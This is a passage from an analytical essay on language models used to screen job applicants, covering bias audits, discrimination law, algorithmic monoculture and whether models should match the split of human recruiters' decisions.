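About 2% of the advertisements explicitly asked for a man or a woman. Llama 3.1 chose a man for 87% of those that asked for men and a woman for 90% of those that asked for women. If the reference population is the employers who wrote these advertisements, the model matches it quite well. Its choices are also openly discriminatory, and many jurisdictions prohibit such requests.

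*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) tested 22 models on whole CVs. Each model saw 700 job descriptions from 70 professions, each with two CVs for that profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. The models then chose again with the names swapped. They picked the CV with the woman's name 56.9% of the time, so switching a CV from a man's name to a woman's raised its chance of being picked from 43.1% to 56.9% on average. All 22 models favored the woman's name. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", and balanced which label stood for which sex, the preference disappeared.

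The models came much closer to parity when they rated the same CVs one at a time from 1 to 10. Women scored 0.09 standard deviations higher overall, and the difference wasn't statistically significant for any single model. Choosing between two CVs probably magnifies a weak preference. Two well-matched CVs might both get an 8, and a slight preference for one name could be too small to change either score but large enough to decide which CV is chosen. An employer that uses a model first to score applicants and later to choose between finalists could pass an audit of the first stage and fail one of the second.

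Rozado's CVs were synthetic and closely matched, so the experiment doesn't show how much names matter when one candidate is clearly better. The preference also depended on whether the outcome was favourable. In Rozado's other experiments, where the models chose people for unfavourable outcomes such as layoffs and evictions, they picked women 48.7% of the time.

Other audits suggest that the direction of the bias varies. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews several of them and contrasts the frequent finding that models favour women with a study in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job descriptions. It suggests that the direction may depend on how the task is framed. So an employer can't assume that an audit of the same model on another company's task applies to its own task.

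An average near parity can also hide unequal treatment. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 172,800 combinations of an invented freelancer profile and a project. Names that signalled gender or ethnicity had very little effect on average, but signals of competence affected scores by different amounts for different groups. *JobFair*, a framework for measuring gender bias in hiring, distinguishes "level bias", a difference in average outcomes, from "spread bias", a difference in how much outcomes vary. Spread matters if an employer interviews only the top scorers, because a group whose scores vary more will have more people above a high cut-off even if its average is the same. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines both group averages and unusually large score differences between names on the same résumé. The group averages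 differed significantly but only by small amounts.

The scores that Hoffmann and colleagues collected were also very stable, with only 2.48% of the combinations getting a different score over three runs. If an employer applied a fixed cut-off to scores like these, hardly any decisions would change on repetition, so the model would not reproduce a 40:60 split among recruiters. On this evidence, a model can have little average bias between groups and still be far from matching the split in human decisions.

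Neither Rozado nor Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi collected recruiters' decisions on the same files. Their results show that the models treated equally qualified people differently, but not whether the models had copied a human gap of that size or had one of their own. This distinction matters a lot for matching but not for per-answer fairness. If recruiters would have chosen men and women equally often, a model that favours women fails on both matching and per-answer fairness.

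### Why one answer can't reveal the bias

If a model randomises, a single rejection is compatible with any chance of advancing below 100%. Even one answer under each name barely helps an auditor tell whether the model treats the names differently. Two independent answers differ 50% of the time if the chances of advancing are 50% under one name and 35% under the other, and 49% of the time if the chance is 42.5% under both.

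The auditor would need about 170 answers under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. Far fewer are needed if the auditor can reuse the same random number for both names, because the name then causes every difference. With 20 such pairs, the chance of seeing at least one difference is 96%. If the software reports each applicant's chance directly, one comparison is enough.

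Even with a deterministic model, an auditor still has to test many files, because swapping the name on one file can miss a weak preference if that file is far from the cut-off. Whether or not the model is deterministic, a rejected applicant can't run these tests from her own result, so someone with access to the software has to run them for her.

### What the law tests

Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026) explains how the two main kinds of discrimination claim in American law apply to criminal records. Disparate treatment means treating comparable applicants differently because of a characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means that a neutral policy disproportionately excludes a group and isn't "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".

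Disparate treatment is close to a failure of per-answer fairness. If an applicant's name lowers her chance of being chosen from 50% to 35%, she may have a disparate treatment claim regardless of the employer's overall impact ratio. But such claims generally require intent, and it is unclear how a court would treat an employer that had only asked for a faithful copy of its recruiters' decisions. Disparate impact starts from a failure of group fairness, and the employer would have to justify the procedure. Evidence that its recruiters would have made the same choices wouldn't show that the people they prefer do the job better.

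The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. This is a rule of thumb, so an employer can be in compliance with a ratio of 0.70 or in violation with a ratio of 0.85.

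Federal agencies are now abandoning the guidelines. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) submitted a final rule for White House review on 16 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The rule would withdraw the interpretive parts of the EEOC's version, which probably include the guidance on identifying adverse impact. The EEOC plans for the rule to take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

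Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* describes how the commission had already stopped pursuing most complaints that allege disparate impact alone. But the prohibition is part of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which only Congress can change, and private plaintiffs can still sue. An employer whose matched model has an impact ratio of 0.70 would therefore still risk liability even without the guidelines.

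New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor examine it every year and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the auditor to swap names on otherwise identical applications or submit the same application twice. A model could therefore have an impact ratio of 1.00 in the audit while favouring men for some jobs and women for others.

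The European Union's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Providers of this software will have to manage risks, examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and design the system for human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act sets no impact ratio and doesn't require a model to match human decisions. The providers' duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Existing European law against employment discrimination applies in the meantime.

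None of these laws addresses random draws directly, but several of their provisions affect them. Impact ratios are unreliable when a model chooses randomly among few applicants. If two groups of 50 people each have a 40% chance of advancing, the ratio will fall below 0.80 by chance about a third of the time. With 2,000 people in each group, this would almost never happen. An employer with few applicants could therefore appear to discriminate after a fair draw, and an auditor would do better to compare the groups' recorded chances of advancing than their results.

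Title VII also forbids employers from adjusting the results of employment tests on the basis of race or sex. Correcting a gap by explicitly raising the chance for name B's group alone would therefore be legally risky if a court regarded the screening as a test. Removing the name and using one rate for everybody is safer.

In Europe, the main difficulty is likely to be explaining the decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, including the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If a random draw settled the outcome, an honest explanation to the applicant would presumably have to include that fact and the odds.

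## Whether shared models reject the same people everywhere, and whether matching would help

Audits and discrimination law mostly examine one employer at a time, but people looking for work usually apply to several. Suppose the applicant with the 60:40 application sends it to ten employers that all use the same kind of screening software. The chance that all ten reject her depends on how the software decides and on the unit of draw.

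| How the ten employers decide | Chance that all ten reject her | Employers that advance her, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer everywhere | 100% | 0 |
| Matching, one draw for all ten | 60% | 4 |
| Matching, two vendors with one draw each | 36% | 4 |
| Matching, a separate draw for each employer | 0.6% | 4 |

The last three rows all match the recruiters' frequencies, but their rates of systemic rejection differ by up to a hundredfold. Matching therefore protects her only if the draws are also independent of one another.

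Employers could lose this independence without noticing. For example, software that computes its draw from the text of an application gives the same result at every employer that uses it. An applicant who sends an unchanged CV a year later also gets the same result. The vendor could fix the first problem by adding the employer's name to the text before computing the draw. This wouldn't disadvantage the employer, which would still advance the same share of applicants.

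Separate draws help people much less if most recruiters would reject them. If 95 of 100 recruiters would turn someone down, ten independent matched draws will all be rejections 60% of the time.

### Four million applications through one vendor

The best evidence on repeated rejection in real hiring comes from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained its records of 4,197,168 applications, which about 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The employers' shared use of pymetrics is a case of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms.

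Applicants play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those above 0.5, who make up 58% of applicants on average. The others are unlikely to advance. The company reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session can count against her at several employers.

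Bommasani and colleagues first looked for racial disparities. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But when they checked each position separately, they found that 10.6% of positions had a statistically significant adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% had one on Asian applicants. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If pymetrics had recommended both groups for those positions at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed.

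These figures cover only the 40% of applicants who stated their race. They are still striking, because pymetrics tries to remove such disparities from every model and applicants never give their names in the games. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guessed in an interview for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab that the games pick up behaviour that works as a proxy for race (Smith, 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*).

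Systemic rejection is harder to study in these records because 84% of the applicants applied only once. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% (about 21 people) of the only 522 who applied to ten. Some repeated rejections were automatic, since 42 of the models served more than one company and gave an applicant the same score at each. But few people applied to two employers that shared a model, so most repeated rejections came from different models by the same vendor.

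To judge whether 10% and 4% are high, Bommasani and colleagues calculated what share of people would be rejected everywhere if each decision were independent. They got this baseline by multiplying the positions' rejection rates. For example, if one position rejects 40% of its applicants and another rejects 50%, the baseline for people who apply to both is 20%. If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the data, the baseline would be about 3% for four applications and 0.02% for ten. The observed rates were well above the baseline for every number of applications.

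Bommasani and colleagues then made the same comparison with data from an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Each résumé was slightly different, so Bommasani's team treated résumés as the same person's if they shared a name and traits such as race, age group and club memberships. The baseline fitted this data well.

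| Applications per invented person | Number of people | Rejected everywhere, baseline | Rejected everywhere, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |

Finally, they tested whether people could escape systemic rejection by applying more widely. They had pymetrics run the game results of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models and got results for 939. Everyone passed at least 52 models. Because nobody applies to 495 jobs, they also limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with the models that had actually screened her, which left an average of 145 per person. People applying to a random selection of these would need 25 applications to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten under the independence baseline.

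### Lasting differences between applicants

Repeated rejection can exceed the baseline even if employers decide independently, because some applicants are more attractive to employers than others. So we can't conclude from the extra rejections alone that the shared vendor caused them.

Suppose independent employers each accept half of all applicants 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. The average rejection rate is 50%, so the baseline for four applications is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. But the actual rate of systemic rejection is the average of 0.2⁴ and 0.8⁴, or 20.6%. For ten applications, the baseline is 0.1% and the actual rate is 5.4%. Gaps as large as those in the pymetrics data can therefore arise without a shared algorithm.

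If r is an applicant's own rejection rate, the share of people whom k independent employers all reject is the average of rᵏ. The baseline averages r first and then raises the result to the power k, which never gives a larger share. With two applications, the difference is the variance of r. So the baseline is correct only if every applicant has the same chance of rejection.

That was nearly true in the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who designed their résumés to be similarly appealing. The résumés did signal different races and ages, but this would barely have affected the comparison. Even if half of the invented applicants were rejected ten percentage points more often than the other half, the share rejected by both of two employers would be only 0.25 points above the baseline. The baseline was therefore almost certain to fit if the companies decided separately. If the résumés had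 varied widely in quality, the same companies would probably have produced more systemic rejection than the baseline predicts.

Bommasani and colleagues mention that the résumés were equally appealing, but they leave this out when they discuss how the two datasets differ. There they list the type of outcome, the seniority of the jobs and the countries, and argue that the different acceptance rates can't explain the result because the baseline adjusts for them. The baseline adjusts for average rates, but not for variation between applicants. The researchers suggest that the extra rejections "may be" distinctive of centralised algorithmic screening, although elsewhere they say more firmly that monoculture changes how the labour market works.

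They acknowledge that they couldn't measure applicants' quality, and that this affects their finding about repeated rejection but not the one about adverse impact. In the interview with Smith, Kathleen Creel says the study shows the effect of a shared vendor in real hiring data, while Bana says it contains no causal evidence. Bana's description seems more accurate.

Another distortion is that people who find a job stop applying, so those with ten applications probably include an unusual number whom employers keep rejecting. The simulation avoids this problem because it starts from a random sample of applicants, but it still includes lasting differences between them. The least successful person passed about 11% of the models, so if she applied to ten at random, all ten would reject her about a third of the time.

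A better test would put the same real applicants through several unrelated screening methods. If all of those methods rejected the same person as often as the shared vendor's models do, the vendor wouldn't be the main cause. Even then, consistent differences in applicants' results wouldn't necessarily reflect differences in merit. Someone who is slow at online games might do badly with every pymetrics model and still be excellent at the job. The records show that the models tend to make the same decision about a person, but not whether those decisions are correct.

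### Language models from different companies

Employers could use different models instead of sharing a vendor. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much this would help. (This is a different Kim from the one behind the proportionality axiom.) They asked 20 language models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI to score how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, a total of 1,800 pairs. They also rated 450 of the pairs by hand, and defined a model's error as the difference between its score and the human rating.

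The errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, where 1 would mean they always moved together. Part of this may come from the human ratings, because one odd rating makes all 20 models look wrong in the same direction. But models also made similar errors on multiple-choice questions, where the right answer is less open to dispute. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve.

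Kim and colleagues then simulated employers that all had the same job to fill and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). If all 20 used the same model, 75% would get no interview. When each employer picked one of the models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. The figure was somewhat higher when employers used only the newest models or only one company's models. Using different models therefore helped a great deal, but the decisions were still far from independent.

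Some of the people in that 20% may have been unsuitable for the job, as Kim and colleagues point out. They took 20 résumés from each of three fields: general IT, web development, and consulting and finance. Each simulated market had a single job description, so about 40 of the 60 applicants came from a different field. Given that, the 12 who got no interview don't seem like many. The simulation is good evidence that different models agree, but weaker evidence that they exclude people unfairly.

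Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, investigated where this agreement comes from. They tested ten fairly small open models, each from a different provider, before and after post-training, the later stage of training. The models chose between two invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers varied one candidate's race, sex and age, and had each model make each choice 20 times. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked her less than half the time.

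By this measure, post-training raised systemic exclusion from 5.6% to 17.3%. The rate would have been about 1% if each model had independently favoured one of the two candidates at random, and about 50% if all ten had always agreed. Qualifications probably account for most of the added agreement. Measures of how well a candidate's job titles, degree and skills suited the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the models' choices before post-training and 16.5% afterwards. This is good for employers, but it means the models turn down the same weaker candidates.

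Post-training also made eight of the ten models less favorable to older candidates. Afterwards, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for candidates aged 45 to 58 and 14.5% for those aged 22 to 35. A bias like this is more serious if most models share it, because older applicants then have few employers to turn to.

Bone and colleagues' measure of exclusion matters for matching because it in effect assumes that each employer acts on its model's more frequent answer. A candidate whom every model picks 45% of the time therefore counts as excluded. But if ten employers each acted on one independent answer from one of these models, all ten would reject her only 0.25% of the time. Sampling a single answer would reduce exclusion, but only if models' answers about such candidates vary, and current models tend to give the same answer repeatedly.

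### When the number of jobs is fixed

All of these studies count rejections at an early stage of hiring. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that who ends up with a job matters more. If there are 100 applicants and 90 jobs, ten people will not get a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. An applicant who just misses out at the first employer moves up the list for the next, because the first employer has hired the person above her. A shared algorithm leaves more people without work only if employers hire everyone above a fixed score. But that assumes there are more jobs when employers use different algorithms, which Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to expect.

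Suppose 100 people all have 60:40 applications and ten employers have one job each. With matching, each employer interviews about 40 people, so there are about 400 interviews however the draws are made. If one draw per applicant decides the outcome at every employer, about 40 people get ten interviews each and 60 get none. If each employer draws separately, about 99 people get at least one interview, and the average is four. In both cases, 90 people end up without a job because there are only ten jobs.

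Hedden and Raghavan think passing a screen often does little for someone who doesn't get the job, although they accept that an interview can give her confidence and practice. But separate draws can change who gets the ten jobs. If interviews reveal things that aren't in the file, the employers have a better chance of finding the best people among 99 candidates than among 40. They would also compete less for the same candidates.

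They also doubt that a shared algorithm would keep the same people out of work year after year. Any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent performance, and a group of different algorithms could reject the same people just as persistently. It is also unclear whether sharing an algorithm puts whole social groups at greater risk. If every available algorithm ranked some group last, sharing one would guarantee that some group fared worst everywhere. But if none of them did, sharing one would guarantee that no group was entirely left out, whereas separate algorithms could still leave one out by accident.

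### Who gains and who loses from a shared algorithm

Economic models suggest that monoculture can harm employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, considered two firms that hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use its own method or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Hedden and Raghavan explain that each firm can do better by choosing the shared algorithm, whatever the other does, yet the two firms together can hire weaker people than if both had used their own methods.

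Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, one firm after the other. One applicant, Dana, is far better than the other two, who are equally good. The shared algorithm ranks Dana first 50% of the time, second 25% of the time and third 25% of the time. If both firms use it, they hire its top two candidates, so Dana gets a job 75% of the time. Each firm's own method ranks her first only 45% of the time, and second or third 27.5% of the time each. But if both firms use their own methods, her chance of a job rises to 77%, because the second firm judges her independently if the first passes her over.

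Each firm still has a reason to use the shared algorithm. If the other firm uses it, a firm hires Dana 37.5% of the time with the algorithm and 37.2% with its own method. If the other firm doesn't, the figures are 42% and 39%.

The loss in this example is small, and Hedden and Raghavan also call the loss in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model modest. (Raghavan is an author of both papers.) They cite a related result in which the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one firms reach by pursuing their own interests, and they expect the gap to be much smaller except in unusual cases. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also puts an upper limit on the loss in a hiring market of this kind, and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

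Applicants may even gain on average. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) model a market with many employers and more applicants than jobs. Employers all want the best applicants but can only estimate how good each one is. Applicants prefer different employers. Under monoculture, all employers have the same estimate, so anyone who gets one offer gets offers from everybody and can choose her favourite. Under polyculture, where each employer makes its own estimate, she may get an offer only from her tenth choice. The same number of people find work either way, but those hired are happier with their employers under monoculture.

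The benefit is uneven. A strong applicant whose shared estimate is too low gets no offers under monoculture, but under polyculture some employer will probably recognise her ability. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of employers grows, those under polyculture come close to hiring only the best applicants, if very large errors are rare enough. Hedden and Raghavan note a later result that if large errors are common, hiring under polyculture can become no better than choosing at random.

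Peng and Garg's findings also bear on whether each applicant should get one matched draw for all employers or a separate draw at each. They compare their findings with research on school admissions, where giving each child one lottery number for all schools places more children in their first choice than using a separate number at each school. Similarly, if the number of jobs is fixed, a matched draw could help its winners get the jobs they want most, while separate draws would spread interviews among more people. Which is better depends partly on how much getting a first interview matters compared with having a choice of offers.

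Separate draws also favour people who can send many applications. With one draw for all employers, the borderline applicant has a 40% chance of at least one interview however many she applies to. With separate draws, her chance is 40% with one application and 99.4% with ten. Peng and Garg mention that among people applying to American colleges, those who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. Job applications are usually free, but they take time, and someone caring for a child may not be able to send ten.

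Kim and colleagues tested these predictions in 1,500 simulated markets, each with 60 applicants and 30 employers that had one job each. When all employers used the same language model, the applicants with the highest human ratings were less likely to get a job than when employers used different models. But those who got a job were more likely to get one they wanted. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job if all employers used the same model, and raised it about sevenfold if employers ranked applicants at random.

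In one result, employers did best with the newest models, even though these agreed with one another more than randomly chosen models did. Better accuracy apparently made up for the loss of variety. An employer that picked a weaker model to be different from its competitors could therefore make hiring worse.

### Matching compared with using different models

To compare matching with other approaches, suppose the two kinds of applicant described earlier are equally common, and that 80% of recruiters would advance each applicant of one kind while 20% would advance each applicant of the other. Everyone applies to ten employers.

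| How the employers decide | Systemic rejection, stronger half | Systemic rejection, weaker half | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer everywhere | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Matching, one draw for all | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Matching, separate draws | almost 0% | 10.7% | 5.4% |

With one draw for all employers, matching doesn't reduce systemic rejection but moves some of it from weaker applicants to stronger ones. With separate draws, matching reduces the total by almost nine-tenths. An auditor who used the independence baseline would still be suspicious, because 5.4% is far above 0.1%, even though the draws are independent.

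Using different models gives no such guarantee, because it helps only if the models disagree, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that they often won't. Separate draws from one matched model are independent by design, as long as the software makes them properly. So if the only aim is to stop one model's verdict from deciding an applicant's outcome everywhere, separate draws are more dependable than different models.

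But different models can supply information that random draws can't. One might use a work sample and another a reference, and the reference could reveal a talent that the work sample didn't show. Drawing ten times from a matched model with the same 40% probability adds no information about the applicant. At best, it reproduces what ten recruiters would decide after reading the same file.

Employers could also use the recruiters' shares as scores, as a defender of consistency would. A simulation by Hedden and Raghavan supports this. In it, each employer judged 1,000 candidates with some error, and averaging all the employers' estimates into one shared ranking led to the best hires. Hires were slightly worse when each employer used its own estimates, and worst when every employer used the estimates of just one. But a shared ranking brings back the original problem, because every employer prefers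 the same people. Hedden and Raghavan add that combining many methods may be too expensive in practice.

A more even spread of chances is not always fairer. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if two people ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, always choosing the first is closer to those chances than tossing a coin. Separate draws protect people from repeated bad luck but don't correct unfair chances.

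Matching could also spread discrimination more evenly among employers. Bone and colleagues note that in Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment, discrimination against Black applicants varied greatly between employers. Suppose that two of ten employers would never advance someone because of her name, while the other eight would advance her half the time. The chance that all ten would reject her is 0.4%. If they instead used a model that matched their combined decisions, each would advance her 40% of the time, and the chance that all ten would reject her would be 0.6%. The difference is small, but she could no longer improve her chances by finding out which two employers to avoid, because every employer would penalise her name a little.

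Since no single employer can see patterns like these, Bone and colleagues want regulators to use standard audits that measure how closely different firms' hiring biases agree. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the reports American employers already file contain only totals, so regulators can't use them to track an applicant across employers. They suggest that agencies get the data from vendors, which often hold the results of many applications by the same person. A vendor that offered matching could record each applicant's chance and each employer's draw together, so an auditor could check whether the draws were independent.

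## Whose decisions to match, and how far current models are from them

A matched model might advance an applicant 40% of the time or 60%, depending on whose decisions it matches. Sorensen and colleagues list having to choose a population in advance as a limitation of distributional pluralism, and ask whom a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT should represent. An employer filling a vacancy has a narrower choice. It could match the model to its own recruiters, recruiters across its sector, experts in the job, or the public.

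### Four possible reference populations

If a model matches the decisions of an employer's own recruiters, applicants' chances stay roughly as they were before the employer used the model. Choosing this target assumes that the recruiters' decisions, including their prejudices, were good enough to repeat. It also requires several recruiters to read the same application, which usually goes to only one. Records of 500 ordinary decisions would be enough to estimate the overall advance rate to within about four percentage points, but they contain only one decision per applicant.

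Once the software is in use, recruiters' decisions may also stop being independent of it. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026) describes a system that showed recruiters its predictions about features of an application, such as whether the candidate's seniority suited the vacancy, before they confirmed or changed them. The language model that had labelled the system's training data agreed with the recruiters on 924 of 927 values. The paper reports this as agreement in normal use, not accuracy against an independent judgement. An employer that estimated its human distribution from records like these might largely be copying its own software.

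Recruiters across the sector are a much larger group, so one person's habits matter less. But matching them assumes they are all doing the same task. If some work for firms that want a specialist and others for firms that want a generalist, their combined split partly reflects hiring policies this employer doesn't have. The available studies are also small. Lerner and Bergman's had 76 recruiters and Kickresume's had six, so neither could have had 100 people judge each résumé.

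Some researchers use models in place of missing data on recruiters. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) simulates inconsistency among recruiters with three language models, whose final judgements differed on 39% of résumés. That figure doesn't measure how often recruiters disagree, and a system that matched it would be matching other models. It would be better to show recruiters the same material the models are given. Hoffmann and colleagues say that their experiment with invented freelancer profiles would readily extend to human recruiters.

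Experts in the job, such as senior nurses for a nursing post, may be better than recruiters at judging whether someone could do the work. But matching their decisions assumes that ability to do the work should decide who gets an interview, and it leaves out things recruiters may know more about, such as the firm's hiring policy. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) asked 15 experts to check job descriptions and pairs of résumés for 14 roles. In each pair, one résumé was a copy of the other with qualifications added or removed. The experts' agreement averaged 81%, which is lower than one might expect for such simple comparisons. With about one expert per role, though, the exercise couldn't measure how human decisions varied on any of the résumés.

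The public has a claim to a say because most people apply for jobs at some point, but few people can tell a good application for a surgical post from a mediocre one. Researchers have plenty of data on the public, though most of it is about opinions. Wu and Bodhwani sort studies by the people whose answers a model should match. Of their 18 entries for distributional pluralism, ten concern countries or regions, five social or demographic subgroups, and three an undivided population. Their scheme has no category for professions.

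Whose decisions a model should match depends on the reason for matching. If the aim is to preserve the chances that applicants already had, the employer's own recruiters are the right population. If disagreement is valuable because it carries information about merit, experts in the job are better. The argument for a proportional say supports matching the public, or at least the people whom the decisions affect. None of these arguments particularly favours recruiters across the sector, who are mainly convenient for a vendor that wants to sell one model to many employers.

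### Weights and hidden subgroups

A population made up of several groups also needs weights. Wu and Bodhwani write the overall share as a weighted average of the groups' shares:

P_H(y | x) = Σ w_g(x) P_H(y | x, g)

Here w_g(x) is group g's proportion of the population, and the groups must not overlap. Suppose that 80% of hospital recruiters would advance an application, but only 20% of recruiters at private clinics would. If the two groups are the same size, the overall share is 50%. If a survey reaches 70 hospital recruiters for every 30 from clinics, the overall share comes out at 62%, so the target moves by 12 points even though no recruiter has changed their mind.

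In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a model that swaps two groups' rates has an overall distance of 0 but a distance of 0.6 from each group. The overall distance is 0 only because the groups are the same size. If 70% of a model's customers are hospitals and it swaps the two rates above, it advances the application 38% of the time. The customers' recruiters would advance it 62% of the time, so the overall distance rises to 0.24.

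So a vendor that reports an overall match should also report the match for each kind of employer. Wu and Bodhwani warn that dividing people into finer groups leaves fewer in each, which makes the estimates less certain. A survey of 100 recruiters may include only eight from small clinics, too few to establish what small clinics want.

### How precisely a sample fixes the target

Even for a single group, the target is an estimate. If a share p comes from a random sample of n recruiters, its 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a share of 40 out of 100 recruiters, the margin is just under 10 percentage points.

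This error also affects the measured distance. Suppose 40% of all recruiters would advance an application, and a model advances it exactly 40% of the time. A sample of recruiters will usually give a slightly different share, so the model will appear to miss the target. The table shows by how much, on average.

| Recruiters who read the file | Margin of error | Average distance measured for a perfectly matched model |
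|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 points | 0.12 |
| 100 | 10 points | 0.04 |
| 400 | 5 points | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 0.01 |

With ten readers per file, even a perfect model would therefore get an average distance of 0.12. An employer that tests many applications can allow for this because it knows roughly how much distance sampling alone produces, but it still can't tell which individual applications the model gets wrong.

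Collecting the readings would take about 430 hours of recruiters' time if 100 recruiters each judged 500 applications at 31 seconds apiece, the median in Lerner and Bergman's study. The formula also assumes that the recruiters are a random sample. If most of them volunteered because they care about fair hiring, a larger sample wouldn't remove the bias.

### Three ways to read a model's distribution

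The comparison also requires the model's own distribution. A researcher can read the probability the model assigns to each option, submit the same application many times and count the replies, or ask the model what percentage of recruiters would advance the applicant. The first two methods should agree if the model answers immediately at a temperature of 1, but they may not if it reasons first.

A model that puts nearly all its probability on one reply can still state the human distribution accurately when asked for a percentage. If the question is "What percentage of recruiters would advance this?", it can answer "40%" almost every time. If the question is "Advance or reject?", it can't reproduce a 40:60 split, because that would require varying its replies.

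Meister and colleagues measured how much the method matters on three sets of survey questions, about contentious issues in the United States, attitudes around the world, and which books people would like to read. They told each model which group to represent and in some tests gave it examples of that group's answers. Their 30-answer runs differ slightly from repeated calls, because a model writing a list can follow several As with a B, while each new screening call starts with no record of the last one. The table gives the average total variation distance from the human answers for the three models they tested with every method.

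| Model | Option probabilities | Option probabilities, temperature adjusted | 30 answers in a row | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.244 |

GPT-4 was the worst of the three models by its option probabilities and the best by its stated percentages. The unadjusted option probabilities were worse than giving every option the same probability, which would have scored 0.363. Part of the distance for the 30-answer lists comes from their length, because even 30 draws from the true human distribution would have been 0.115 away from it on average.

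Even the stated percentages put more than a fifth of the probability on the wrong options. Meister and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to estimate how groups would answer two of the three sets of questions. The workers' estimates were an average distance of 0.250 from the groups' actual answers, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4. Meister and colleagues don't find this encouraging, because people are known to guess poorly what their political opponents think, and nobody would base social science on such guesses. An employer should be equally reluctant to replace a survey of recruiters with a model's estimate of their answers.

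The models also tended to stereotype. When they answered as Democrats without being given examples, they assigned a 13% probability to being "very unlikely" to read a given book, while 33% of real Democrats chose that answer. A model asked to decide as a hospital recruiter could similarly exaggerate what hospitals look for.

### Describing the split without following it

Meister and colleagues' models all date from 2024 or earlier, but more recent work also finds a gap between the percentages models state and the answers they give. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three open models to answer the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, as people from each of 66 countries and regions. They compared each model's stated percentages with the probabilities it assigned to the answer options, which they treat as its behaviour. The most likely answer differed between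 the two on 37% of the questions.

The stated percentages were spread much more like people's answers than the option probabilities were. On a measure of evenness, people averaged 0.77, stated percentages 0.83 to 0.87 depending on the model, and option probabilities 0.17 to 0.51. But the two methods were about equally good at identifying the most common answer in a country, so the advantage of asking for percentages was a more realistic spread rather than a better idea of what people think.

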